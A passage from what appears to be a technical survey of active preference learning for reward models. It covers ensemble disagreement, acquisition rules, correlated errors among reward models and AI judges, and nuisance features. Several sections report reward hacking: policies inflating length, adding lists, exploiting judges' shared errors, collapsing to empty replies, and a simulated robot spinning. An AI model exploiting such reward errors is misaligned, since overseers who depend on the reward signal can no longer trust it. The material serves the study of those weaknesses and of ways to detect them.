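- pick the one where the predicted preference is closest to 50%
- pick an ensemble member at random, then the comparison to which it gives the highest reward
- pick the comparison on which the members' predicted preferences vary most.

None of the last three significantly outperformed random selection on Reddit posts or on news articles, which the models had not seen in training.

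This could have happened because the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were poor, because the rules used them badly, or because all the comparisons were about equally informative. To test the first explanation, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They trained ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions. Since they knew the correct probability for every comparison, they could measure each ensemble's error and check whether its members disagreed more where the error was larger.

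Disagreement among ensemble members was only weakly correlated with error. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if disagreement ordered the comparisons perfectly by error, was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Even at 0.36, disagreement explains only 13% of the variation. Training each member on a different random half of the data made no significant difference.

Gleave and Irving blame the pretrained model that all the ensemble members shared. They see a conflict between fine-tuning and disagreement-based selection as ways of saving labels. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the reward model stays close to the pretrained model, but this also leaves the members little room to differ. They suggest pretraining several smaller models instead, and think that ensembles with thousands of members might also work.

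They explain separately that picking predictions near 50% failed because the amount of noise in people's answers varied greatly between comparisons, so a prediction near 50% often meant that people were split. Ensemble variance should avoid this problem, but only if it reflects gaps in what the ensemble has learned rather than noise in people's answers.

Selection may help more than the experiment showed. Gleave and Irving point out that it covered one fairly narrow task, and that newly written summaries might have been more informative than any in the pool. There was also little room for improvement, since a model of the same size trained on the whole dataset agreed with the human labels only 61.8% of the time, less than 12 points above chance.

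### A bound that depends on the problem

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives a theory of when careful selection should save many labels. It assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of known features, and describes each pair of replies by z, the list of differences between the two replies' features. The first reply's true reward minus the second's is then z · θ*, where θ* is the list of true weights. The goal is to correctly predict the preferred reply for every pair in the pool.

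The number of labels this takes depends on how large the leads are. A learner can tell which reply is ahead once its error in estimating the lead is smaller than the lead itself. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, a lead half as large needs about four times as many. The main term in Zhao and Jun's bound is

ρ* = min over λ of max over z of [ V(z, λ) / (z · θ*)² ],

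where λ is the share of labels given to each pair and V(z, λ) is the variance of the estimated lead, multiplied by the number of labels. The best λ gives the most help to the pair that is hardest to settle. Earlier guarantees assumed the worst possible problem, whereas this one is smaller when the actual leads are large. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method that is reliable on all problems of this type. Their main term matches it up to logarithms and a constant that depends on the largest lead.

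They also propose a simpler rule, which asks about the pair with the highest value of

D(z) − |estimated lead|,

where D(z) is half the width of the confidence interval for the lead. Suppose one pair has an estimated lead of 3 and an interval of 2 either side. It scores −1, since the first reply is ahead even at the bottom of the interval. A pair with an estimated lead of 0.2 and an interval of 0.5 either side scores 0.3, so the rule asks about that one, although its interval is narrower.

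In their example, d pairs each test a different feature. All the leads are 1 except one, which is a small number ε. A rule based only on interval widths spreads its labels almost evenly and needs about d/ε² of them. The new rule stops labeling the easy pairs early and needs about d + 1/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the first rule needs 10,000 labels and the new rule needs 200.

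However, about half of the 200 labels go to the pair where a mistake matters least, since a lead of 0.1 means that people prefer the first reply only 52.5% of the time. The ibuprofen pair is different because the true reply has a large lead, which a few answers would establish. The hard part is noticing that nobody has asked about it. Zhao and Jun's score can help here too, because the interval stays wide for any untested feature, provided that the feature is on the list.

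Tests on human preferences gave more modest results. Zhao and Jun used a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments collected by the AI company Anthropic, and took the features from a frozen language model. They requested labels in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their rule consistently gave higher accuracy on held-out comparisons than random selection and four other rules. When they used the reward models to pick the best of eight replies, their rule also did better when two larger reward models were used to judge the replies, although some of the confidence intervals included zero improvement. Selection may have worked better here than for Gleave and Irving because a linear reward model's uncertainty can be calculated from a formula, rather than estimated from the spread of a few similar networks.

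### Choosing which replies to compare

Melikidze and colleagues' ActiveUltraFeedback, the method with 20 small heads described earlier, selects from a much richer pool. Thirty language models each answer every prompt, and the selection rule picks two of the thirty replies for a judge to compare. The researchers tested nine rules on about 60,000 prompts. They used the resulting labels to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a chatbot by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a reward model.

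The table gives the improvement over the untrained starting model in percentage points for four of the rules. The chatbot score averages tests of mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and general quality. The researchers treat differences below 0.8 points for the chatbot and 2 points for the reward model as noise.

| Rule | Replies it picks | Chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | +4.6 | +27.8 |
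| InfoMax | The two with the widest range of plausible preferences | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| DRTS | The best under one random draw of rewards and the worst under another | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The two with the largest plausible lead | +12.0 | +33.9 |

InfoMax is the method closest to selecting by disagreement among hypotheses. It did about as well as random selection for the reward model and worse for the chatbot. The large gains came from DRTS and DeltaUCB, which aim to select responses that differ greatly in quality.

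These rules can select very different questions. In the earlier ensemble example, the predicted chance that a person would prefer the short ibuprofen reply to the long one ranged from 27% to 88%. Suppose the pool also contains an excellent reply, with a reward between 3 and 4, and a page of gibberish, with a reward between −3 and −2. The chance of preferring the excellent reply to the gibberish ranges from 99.3% to 99.9%. InfoMax selects the two original replies because that pair has the widest range. DeltaUCB selects the excellent reply and the gibberish, although every hypothesis predicts that a person would prefer the excellent reply.

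The savings were also largest for the chatbot. Chatbots fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than those fine-tuned on 60,000 random pairs, which is the basis for the paper's claim of needing one-sixth of the data. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match training on the full dataset, a saving of about a third. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the gains to clearer training signals, since comparing two good replies gives a noisier signal than comparing a good reply with a bad one. The savings might differ if people were the judges.

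*ActiveDPO* (2025) gives a reason to expect less benefit from labeling pairs with large predicted reward gaps. Labels correct the reward function early in training, when it is often wrong about these pairs, but add little later, when it is usually right. This objection applies more to reward models than to DPO, because a chatbot could still benefit from seeing a clear contrast that the reward model has already learned.

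### Comparisons with random selection in 2026

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection in online DPO, where the chatbot keeps generating new replies as it trains. The active rule first picks the prompts whose replies are least predictable, then the pairs of replies with the largest gap in predicted reward. The experiments used four chatbots of up to 7 billion weights, several judges, and three random seeds per setting.

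The win rate measured how often the judge preferred the trained chatbot to the original. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 settings and the active rule in 10, though many of the differences were smaller than the variation between seeds. With judges from the GPT-5 family, the strongest in the study, random selection had the higher average in all six settings. The active rule took 181 seconds per round of questions and training, compared with 9 seconds for random selection.

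The active rule did help in some unstable settings. With one small chatbot and a judge specialised in safety, random selection lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by almost 10 points on average, because training sometimes collapsed. The active rule left it unchanged. In one such collapse, the chatbot ended up giving only empty replies while its win rate rose above 70%, so the win rates are weak evidence of quality.

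Oh and colleagues think random selection does well because comparisons between the current chatbot's own replies are already informative, and because pretrained models need little steering. The only active selection rule they tested doesn't use disagreement between reward models, so their results are stronger evidence about the drawbacks of selection in general than about ensembles.

*LEMUR* (2026) reports that, in simulated control tasks, picking the most uncertain pairs of clips from a pool ten times larger than needed gave a modest gain over random selection. Clip length mattered much more. Christiano and colleagues had also found that the reward model learned more per question from longer clips, though less per frame. Developers can therefore sometimes get more from each answer by showing longer clips, without measuring uncertainty.

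### Why average accuracy hides an ambiguity

Nearly all these experiments measure average performance, which rare ambiguities hardly affect. Gleave and Irving's test set of Reddit summaries had 50,719 comparisons. If one in fifty thousand medical comparisons were between a curt, true answer and a warm, false one, a medical test set of the same size would contain about one. A reward model that rewards accuracy and one that rewards length would differ only on that comparison, so their averages would differ by 0.002 percentage points. Gleave and Irving's 95% confidence interval for a model of this size was ±3 percentage points.

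Even a more common ambiguity is easy to miss in average accuracy. On Waterbirds, DivDis raised accuracy in the worst group from 34.8% to 82.4%. If that group made up 1% of a test set and nothing else changed, average accuracy would rise by about half a percentage point. A selection rule could also find the ambiguity and still have a lower average than random selection, because labeling unusual pairs leaves fewer labels for ordinary ones.

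DeltaUCB improves the average by selecting pairs on which the hypotheses may already agree. The five-sixths saving in that experiment is therefore weak evidence of how many labels it would take to learn whether people want accuracy or length.

Zhao and Jun's goal of getting every pair right is better in this respect, because a rare pair counts as much as a common one. But it gives a near-tie the same weight as a fatal error, and it covers only pairs in the pool.

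### Planting a known ambiguity

A more direct test is to plant an ambiguity and count how many questions it takes a selection rule to find it. For an ambiguity between accuracy and length, the test could work as follows.

1. Take a set of comparisons with known answers and keep only those in which the accurate reply is also longer. Train the hypotheses on these.
2. Check that a rule based on accuracy and a rule based on length both fit the training set.
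3. Build a pool of new comparisons in which the two properties conflict at a known rate, such as one in a thousand.
4. Let each selection rule ask questions, with a program that always prefers the accurate reply giving the answers.
5. Record how many questions the rule asks before it first selects a conflicting pair.
6. Continue until the retrained reward model prefers the accurate reply in, say, 95% of a separate set of conflicting pairs, and record that number too.

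The second count matters because a network may memorise one surprising answer without changing its general rule. Repeating the test with several planted properties and many random seeds would show how much of the result was luck. Developers should fix their settings before they learn which ambiguity the pool contains, because methods such as D-BAT and DivDis can depend heavily on how often the properties conflict.

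The table shows the range of possible results, calculated as the average number of questions before the first conflicting pair, for random selection and for a perfect rule that always picks a conflicting pair if it sees one.

| Rate of conflicting pairs | Random selection | Perfect rule, 16 candidates per question | Perfect rule, whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 6.7 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 63 | 1 |
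| 1 in 50,000 | 50,000 | 3,125 | 1 |

With Gleave and Irving's 16 candidates per question, no selection rule could reduce the average number of labels needed to find a conflicting pair by more than a factor of 16. If one pair in fifty thousand conflicts, 4,096 random labels would include a conflicting pair 8% of the time, compared with 73% for a rule that always picks a conflicting pair when one is among the candidates. Average accuracy would look the same in both cases.

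Some existing work comes close to this test. Zhao and Jun's example includes one pair that needs far more labels than any other, but it is a calculation about near-ties. The fully correlated version of Waterbirds has a real ambiguity built in, but half of the unlabelled photographs showed a conflict, so random selection would take only two questions on average to find one. Conflicts would need to be much rarer to test how well a method searches for them.

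Developers can use the same records to find out why a rule failed. If the hypotheses agree on the planted pairs, the developers need more varied hypotheses, and a better acquisition score won't help. If the hypotheses disagree on those pairs but the rule keeps selecting others, the problem is the acquisition score. If no planted pair ever appeared among the candidates, the developers need a wider search.

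## When every hypothesis makes the same mistake

If every reward hypothesis scores the false ibuprofen reply above the true one, no acquisition score based on disagreement will select the pair for a person to judge. Developers cannot tell from the scores alone whether the hypotheses are all wrong or all right.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this with a simple decomposition. Write model k's score for a reply as

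r_k = q + c + u_k,

where q is the reply's true quality, c is an error that all the models share, and u_k is model k's own error. If these errors are independent and the models' own errors are equally large, then for K models

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/K

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (K − 1)/K.

The shared error doesn't appear in the second formula. For example, two ensembles might each have five models, with each model's total error having a variance of 1.25. In the first ensemble, shared error accounts for 1 of that 1.25, so the average score has an error variance of 1.05 and the expected disagreement is 0.2. In the second, the models share no error, so the average score has an error variance of 0.25 and the expected disagreement is 1. The second ensemble's average is more accurate, even though its models are expected to disagree five times as much.

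More models or better statistics cannot recover c. Suppose five models all give the kind ibuprofen reply 2 points and the curt one 1 point. The kind reply may be 1 point better, or it may be 1 point worse and all five models may overrate it by 2. Both explanations produce the same ten scores, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

### Twenty-five reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for shared errors in the reward models described earlier, which combined five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds for every task and model size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without contradicting them. Accuracy on familiar data hardly varied among models of the same size trained for the same task.

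The researchers then sampled 16 replies to each prompt from a policy and scored them with each reward model. The table shows how often two reward models gave the same reply the highest score, which would happen 6% of the time by chance.

| Task | Size of reward model | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million weights | 45% | 70% |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 39% | 65% |
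| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 40% | 57% |
| Helpful assistant | 220 million | 41% | 62% |
| Helpful assistant | 770 million | 41% | 58% |
| Helpful assistant | 3 billion | 44% | 55% |

Models from different pretraining runs chose different replies more than half the time at every size. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that a shared pretrained model makes the members of an ensemble too similar.

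Models from the same pretraining run also shared overestimates. When the largest reward models picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, they gave their own picks an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining seed gave those picks 2.63, and models with other seeds gave them 2.35. Accordingly, an ensemble of five pretraining seeds did best. A larger reward model rated that ensemble's picks above the original policy's summaries 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for a single reward model.

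Reinforcement learning moves a policy further from its starting point than picking among samples does. As training went on, the reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank the policy's replies, so a search for disagreement would have found plenty of questions. But Eisenstein and colleagues identified five changes in the policies' behaviour that the ensembles did not prevent.

| Task | Change during training | In the human comparisons |
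|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | Lists appeared in about 50% of replies | About 8% of both preferred and rejected replies had lists |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled | Preferred summaries were slightly longer |
| Reddit summaries | The longest passage copied from the post doubled | Preferred summaries copied slightly more |
| News summaries | Summaries became shorter | No comparisons used |
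| News summaries | Fewer numbers appeared | No comparisons used |

(For the news task, the reward models learned from labels for whether one text follows from another.)

Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that all the members scored these changes as improvements. The evidence is a little weaker for lists, because only three of the five policies trained on single members reached 50%, as did the policy trained on the whole ensemble. The members may therefore have rewarded lists by different amounts. Lists are also the most puzzling case, because they were equally common in preferred and rejected replies, which gives no overall sign that raters liked them.

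The larger reward model that judged the results had learned from the same comparisons and could have had the same faults. The researchers therefore also had the results judged by PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had not seen the comparisons. PaLM 2 judged that more of the policies got worse as they moved further from their starting point. Developers who check an ensemble against another model trained on the same data can miss errors that all the models share.

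### Agreement far from the data

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the shared errors to training, which can push a policy's replies far from the reward models' training data, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Earlier research had found that ensembles underestimate uncertainty for such inputs, though they estimate it well near the boundary between two answers. The researchers did not test their explanation, and they suspect that Monte Carlo dropout has the same weakness.

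Agreement among reward models can grow with distance. Suppose three models have learned from replies that differ in length by up to 100 words, and they give 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 points for every extra 100 words.

| Extra words in the longer reply | Leads under the three models | Predicted chance that a person prefers it | Variance of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 69%, 73%, 77% | 0.001 |
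| 1,000 | 8, 10, 12 | Above 99.9% for all three | Practically zero |

No rater has compared replies that differ by 1,000 words, and many people would dislike the longer one. But all three models now predict with almost complete certainty that the longer reply is better, so variance, vote entropy and mutual information all rank this pair near the bottom. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average score, a common precaution, would not stop a policy from writing the longer reply. The standard deviation rises from 0.2 to 2 points, but the average lead rises from 1 to 10, so the penalised lead still grows from 0.8 to 8.

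Picking the highest-scoring reply makes shared errors worse, even if those errors are equally large everywhere. When a policy writes n replies and an ensemble picks the one it scores highest, it tends to pick one it overrates. Afrin and Shihab prove that, when extreme errors are rare enough, the expected overestimate is at most √(2v ln n), where v is the variance of the average score's error. This leaves out any constant error for the whole prompt, which doesn't affect the choice. For the first ensemble above and 16 replies, the limit is 2.6 points with one model, 2.4 with five and 2.35 with an unlimited number. Nearly all of what remains after averaging comes from the shared error.

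Their own experiment was small but is consistent with this. A weak language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems, and groups of reward models picked one for each problem. Using five reward models instead of one reduced the overestimate substantially, but raised the share of correct picks by only 2.8 percentage points. Only 3% of the language model's answers were right, so there were few correct answers to pick.

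### What reward models inherit from base models

Some shared preferences are in place before reward training begins. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 family and four on Google's Gemma 2. They recorded how each model ranked 263 one-word answers to 54 versions of a simple question. Half the versions were positive, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half were negative, asking for the worst thing. The answers came from a list that psychologists use to measure concern with agency and communion. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", relate to individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", relate to relationships.

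For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative questions. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If both groups follow bell curves, a random member of the higher group exceeds a random member of the lower one about 61% of the time. The difference is easier to see among the ten highest-scoring words, which included an average of five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

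The ten models came from several developers with different training data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then persisted. In runs on a second dataset, with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, about 100,000 seemed necessary to mitigate it. A reward model built on Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the others remained after more than 100,000 comparisons. The researchers call the Qwen result exploratory, and they tracked all these runs with a single question.

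They traced the preferences back to the base models. Before any reward training, Llama gave agency words relatively high probabilities as answers to the positive questions, and Gemma did the same for communion words. Across 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion weights, the Llama model always leaned towards "Freedom" and the Gemma model towards "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

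The comparisons left open how much freedom matters relative to love, and reward models built on different base models resolved this ambiguity differently. Christian and colleagues did not test this, but a committee built entirely on Gemma would probably not flag the question, because its members would start with the same inclination and the same comparisons would leave it in place. A committee with both Gemma and Llama members might flag it, but the two groups overlap so much that it would probably do so only for some pairs of replies. The study doesn't show which family is closer to what people want, so a person would still have to answer the question.

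### How much mixing base models helps

A mixed committee can expose a mistake only if its members come from models that make different mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate between judges, which are models that choose the better of two replies, a task close to that of reward models. The errors of two judges that differed only in training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models.

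A formula from survey statistics converts such correlations into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. Five judges that differ only in seed would be worth about 2.0 independent judges, and five different models about 2.6. However many judges the developers add, the total cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.7 and 4.2.

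*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine language models from seven developers tended to make the same errors. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. On 1,000 comparisons from RewardBench, they were equivalent to 2.0. Models from the same developer had only slightly more similar errors than models from different ones, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges.

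Part of this correlation could come from errors in the answer key, because one wrong label makes all nine judges look wrong together. Afrin and Shihab prove that noise in the standard of comparison looks exactly like a shared error. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent judges, so unclear labels can't explain most of the correlation.

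Larger surveys have also found shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. Models from the same developer did this more often, as did more accurate models, even when their developers differed. When a Google model and a model from another company, Writer, were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Developers who choose base models from different companies could therefore still end up with two near-copies.

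Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured whether the problem grows with capability. Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right, so the measure has to subtract the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

In the simplest version, two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. Two models with 90% accuracy would agree on 82% of questions if their mistakes were independent. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to use the models' probabilities and to count different wrong answers as disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same group from other developers. The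 more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which many reward models start from.

Most of this evidence comes from questions with correct answers, and mistakes about facts may be more alike than preferences about style or values. Models' errors can be just as similar on questions nobody can answer yet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

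Yet these correlations harm voting more than they harm the search for questions to ask a person. When most models make the same mistake, the majority vote is wrong, but a single dissenter is still enough to flag the item. In Kohli's main test the majority was wrong on 280 of 1,000 items, and all nine judges gave the same wrong answer on only 29 of them. Asking a person about every item with any dissent would have caught about 90% of the wrong verdicts, but it would have required checking about 681 items.

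*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives similar figures for 15 models. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so for at least 90% of the majority's mistakes, some model gave the correct answer. Some of these may have been weak models that guessed correctly. A 14–1 split also gets a low disagreement score, so developers with a limited budget might never ask about it.

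These proportions apply to fixed sets of questions, whereas training keeps pushing a policy toward higher scores. A mistake raises the average reward most when every model rewards it, so training favours shared mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which four language models from different families judged a policy's solutions, and their average judgment was the reward. The reward rose more smoothly than with one judge, but the policy still learned to exploit errors the judges shared.

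### Distance and novelty

Eisenstein and colleagues recommend studying methods that explicitly represent how far the policy's replies have moved from those in the human comparisons, but they did not test any. With these distance-aware methods, estimated uncertainty grows as a reply becomes less like those people have judged, even if the hypotheses agree.

One of their suggestions is the Gaussian process, which Chu and Ghahramani applied to preferences in 2005. It predicts the score of a new reply from the scores of similar ones, and similarity falls with distance d as exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a scale that the developers choose or fit. Learning the exact score of one reply removes all the uncertainty about an identical reply, 37% of the variance for a reply one ℓ away, and 2% for a reply two ℓ away. If ℓ is 100 words, comparisons of ordinary replies have almost no influence on the prediction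 for a reply 1,000 words longer. Its predicted lead returns to the starting assumption, usually zero, with a wide margin of error. The pair that the three reward models ranked near the bottom would now rank near the top.

A reply can also be unfamiliar because it combines familiar properties in a new way, as the false ibuprofen reply does. Even a simple Bayesian reward function can detect this. Suppose the weights for accuracy, warmth and length in the earlier example each start from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. After the ten thousand training pairs, the false reply's lead over the true one has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 1.63. The model's prediction is almost certain for another training pair but uncertain for the ibuprofen pair. The earlier ensemble of a hundred members gives the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.08, because its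 starting weights varied much less.

However, distance depends on how the developers measure it. If the embedding represents warmth and length but not accuracy, the ibuprofen pair looks identical to a training pair, so its distance is zero. A distance-aware method built on a single base model therefore misses whatever that model fails to represent, so it can supplement a mixed committee but not replace one.

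A novelty detector ignores reward and picks out policy replies that are unusual compared with those in the human comparisons. It can be as simple as counting lists. If 8% of the replies in the comparisons contain lists, about 8 in a sample of 100 should, give or take 3, so a sample with 50 would clearly stand out. Eisenstein and colleagues counted lists with a text pattern and measured length in characters, but they chose what to measure by reading the policies' output. A classifier trained to distinguish the policy's replies from those in the comparisons could look for differences that nobody had thought to count.

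The drawback is that a novelty score also flags changes that training is supposed to produce. Replies that are more accurate than before are novel, as are replies about a new drug. The score cannot distinguish these from exploits and can only flag them for a person to review. Developers would therefore have to divide their questions between pairs on which the hypotheses disagree and unfamiliar pairs on which they agree.

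Some questions should also cover randomly chosen ordinary pairs on which every hypothesis agrees, because checking only disputed or unusual pairs would miss any errors there. In Kohli's main test, 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, so checking 50 of them at random would have found at least one error 99% of the time. If only one unanimous verdict in fifty thousand were wrong, the same check would find an error about once in a thousand attempts.

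## When hypotheses disagree about features that do not matter

A committee can also disagree a great deal about a question that wastes the rater's time. In pair R, only L favours the long reply, so the answer mainly shows whether length matters. Pair S, which contains the fatal dose, concerns the difference between what is true and what a rater believes, yet mutual information ranked it below R. Developers who send two questions at a time and choose the most informative batch would pick P and R and leave out S.

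Length is a nuisance feature here, a property that predicts the labels but is not what people care about. The problem gets worse with more nuisance features. Suppose the hypotheses disagree on one question about values and 20 about nuisance features, such as bold type or the number of paragraphs, and each answer gives one bit of information. An information score then ranks all 21 questions equally. If ties are broken at random, the question about values comes up eleventh on average, and it is among the first five only 24% of the time.

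### Which features reward models pick up

Causal confusion means relying on a property that merely accompanies the one that matters. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it reward confusion when it happens in reward learning. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They took a skilled policy, replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, and recorded 324 attempts at each task. A program compared every pair of attempts using the true reward, which gave 52,326 labels. They trained a reward network on these labels, then trained a new policy using that network as its reward.

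| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on new comparisons | Success of a policy trained on the learned reward | Success of a policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward function scored the worse policy above the better one, so the problem was in the reward function, not the policy's training. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Fast movement was correlated with slightly higher rewards in the recordings, and the network had given speed a small positive weight. The policy got a high score from that small weight by spinning much faster than the arm ever had in the recordings.

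Tien and colleagues also tried collecting more labels during training. In each of 50 rounds, they recorded ten attempts by the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old recordings, and retrained. Accuracy on comparisons stayed high, but the policy still performed badly. They did not choose these comparisons by disagreement, so the result shows only that labelling the policy's current behaviour may not be enough.

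For language models, Bharadwaj and colleagues measured five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each feature, they collected 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite a reply to each one to exaggerate the feature. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to remove the feature, so that both replies in the final pair were GPT-4o rewrites. Three people, four reward models and three commercial language models judged each pair.

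The reward models preferred the list in 89.5% of the list pairs and the wordier reply in 60.1% of the length pairs. Averaged across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. The reward models contradicted the human majority on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs, but on only about 15% of the list pairs, because people liked the lists too.

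All four reward models learned from the same dataset, and the main results are averages over them. The study therefore shows which features reward models use, but not which would make a committee disagree. If every member rewards lists, the committee has the shared error described earlier, and no question about lists will come up.

Newer models have similar faults. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five strong reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. The models also favored the styles of particular language models and were affected by the order of the answers. *UNMASK* (2026) automatically searched a human-preference benchmark for shortcuts and found that they varied by subject. Markdown headers predicted the label on factual questions, while apologetic refusals predicted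 it on safety questions. Developers may therefore need a different list of nuisance features for each kind of prompt.

### Whether these questions are worth a label

The spinning robot is a good reason to ask about nuisance features. Nobody cares how fast the arm's joints turn, but a reward for speed ruined the policy. Rewarding length can have a similar effect. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, summaries doubled in length during training. A question like R is also efficient because one answer can affect every pair in which length varies. If the rater picks the short reply, the weight on L falls from 25% to about 2%.

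The argument against settling the nuisance features is that each question uses a label that could have gone to S. In the earlier example, settling all 20 takes at least 20 answers, even if the rater never makes a mistake.

Developers can avoid much of this effort by dealing with a known nuisance feature in bulk. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither reply had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected reply, and kept the preferred reply labelled as better. This needed no new human judgments. Retraining on these pairs lowered the average rate at which the models disagreed with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the rate for vagueness fell by 22.8 points. Fein and colleagues reduced some of the simpler biases by adjusting a trained reward model with very few labels.

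Bulk correction assumes that people are indifferent to the feature. After correction, the rate of conflict rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the original models had favoured lists about as often as people did and agreement less often than people did. Whether a feature is a nuisance depends partly on values. Warmth might be irrelevant in a reply about drug storage but matter a great deal in one about a cancer diagnosis.

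A sensible policy is to ask a few questions about each suspected nuisance feature, correct for it in bulk if people don't care about it, and use the remaining labels elsewhere. This works only for features that someone already suspects.

### Why diversity has no neutral measure

The labels alone do not determine which differences between hypotheses are important, so training for diversity, as in DivDis, can still produce hypotheses that disagree about features that do not matter.

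Benoit and colleagues proved that many hypotheses can fit the same labels and differ widely without any of them being useful. A diversity objective therefore has to favour some differences over others, and every measure of distance between hypotheses does this.

Suppose L counts words and a close relative, L2, counts characters. L might disagree with A, the accuracy hypothesis, on ten of 100 pairs of everyday replies, and also on ten of 100 pairs full of long chemical names. It might disagree with L2 on two of the everyday pairs but thirty of the chemical ones. If the distance between two hypotheses is the share of pairs on which they disagree, L is closer to L2 than to A on the everyday pairs, but closer to A on the chemical pairs. Counting all possible replies equally would also skew the measure, because almost every possible string of letters is gibberish, and the distance would mostly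 reflect how the hypotheses score gibberish.

Benoit and colleagues give a simple case in which the choice of measure changes the result. The inputs are points in a square, the true rule separates left from right, and the first hypothesis separates top from bottom. Both rules fit the labelled points but conflict on every unlabelled one. D-BAT's penalty on agreement then produces the true rule as the second hypothesis, while DivDis's penalty on mutual information produces a diagonal rule halfway between the two.

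Simplicity bias does steer real networks towards meaningful rules, but a preference for simple rules is also an assumption about which differences matter. It favours rules based on length over rules based on accuracy because length is easier to compute.

### Deciding which differences count

Developers need some way to decide which differences matter, and they usually rely on the target data. Lee and colleagues say that the unlabelled set can be seen as specifying which kinds of variation matter most. This works if important differences are common in the data. But in ordinary chatbot replies, length and formatting vary in nearly every pair, while a convincing falsehood about a drug may appear once in fifty thousand. A representative target set reflects how often a difference occurs, and rare differences can be the most serious.

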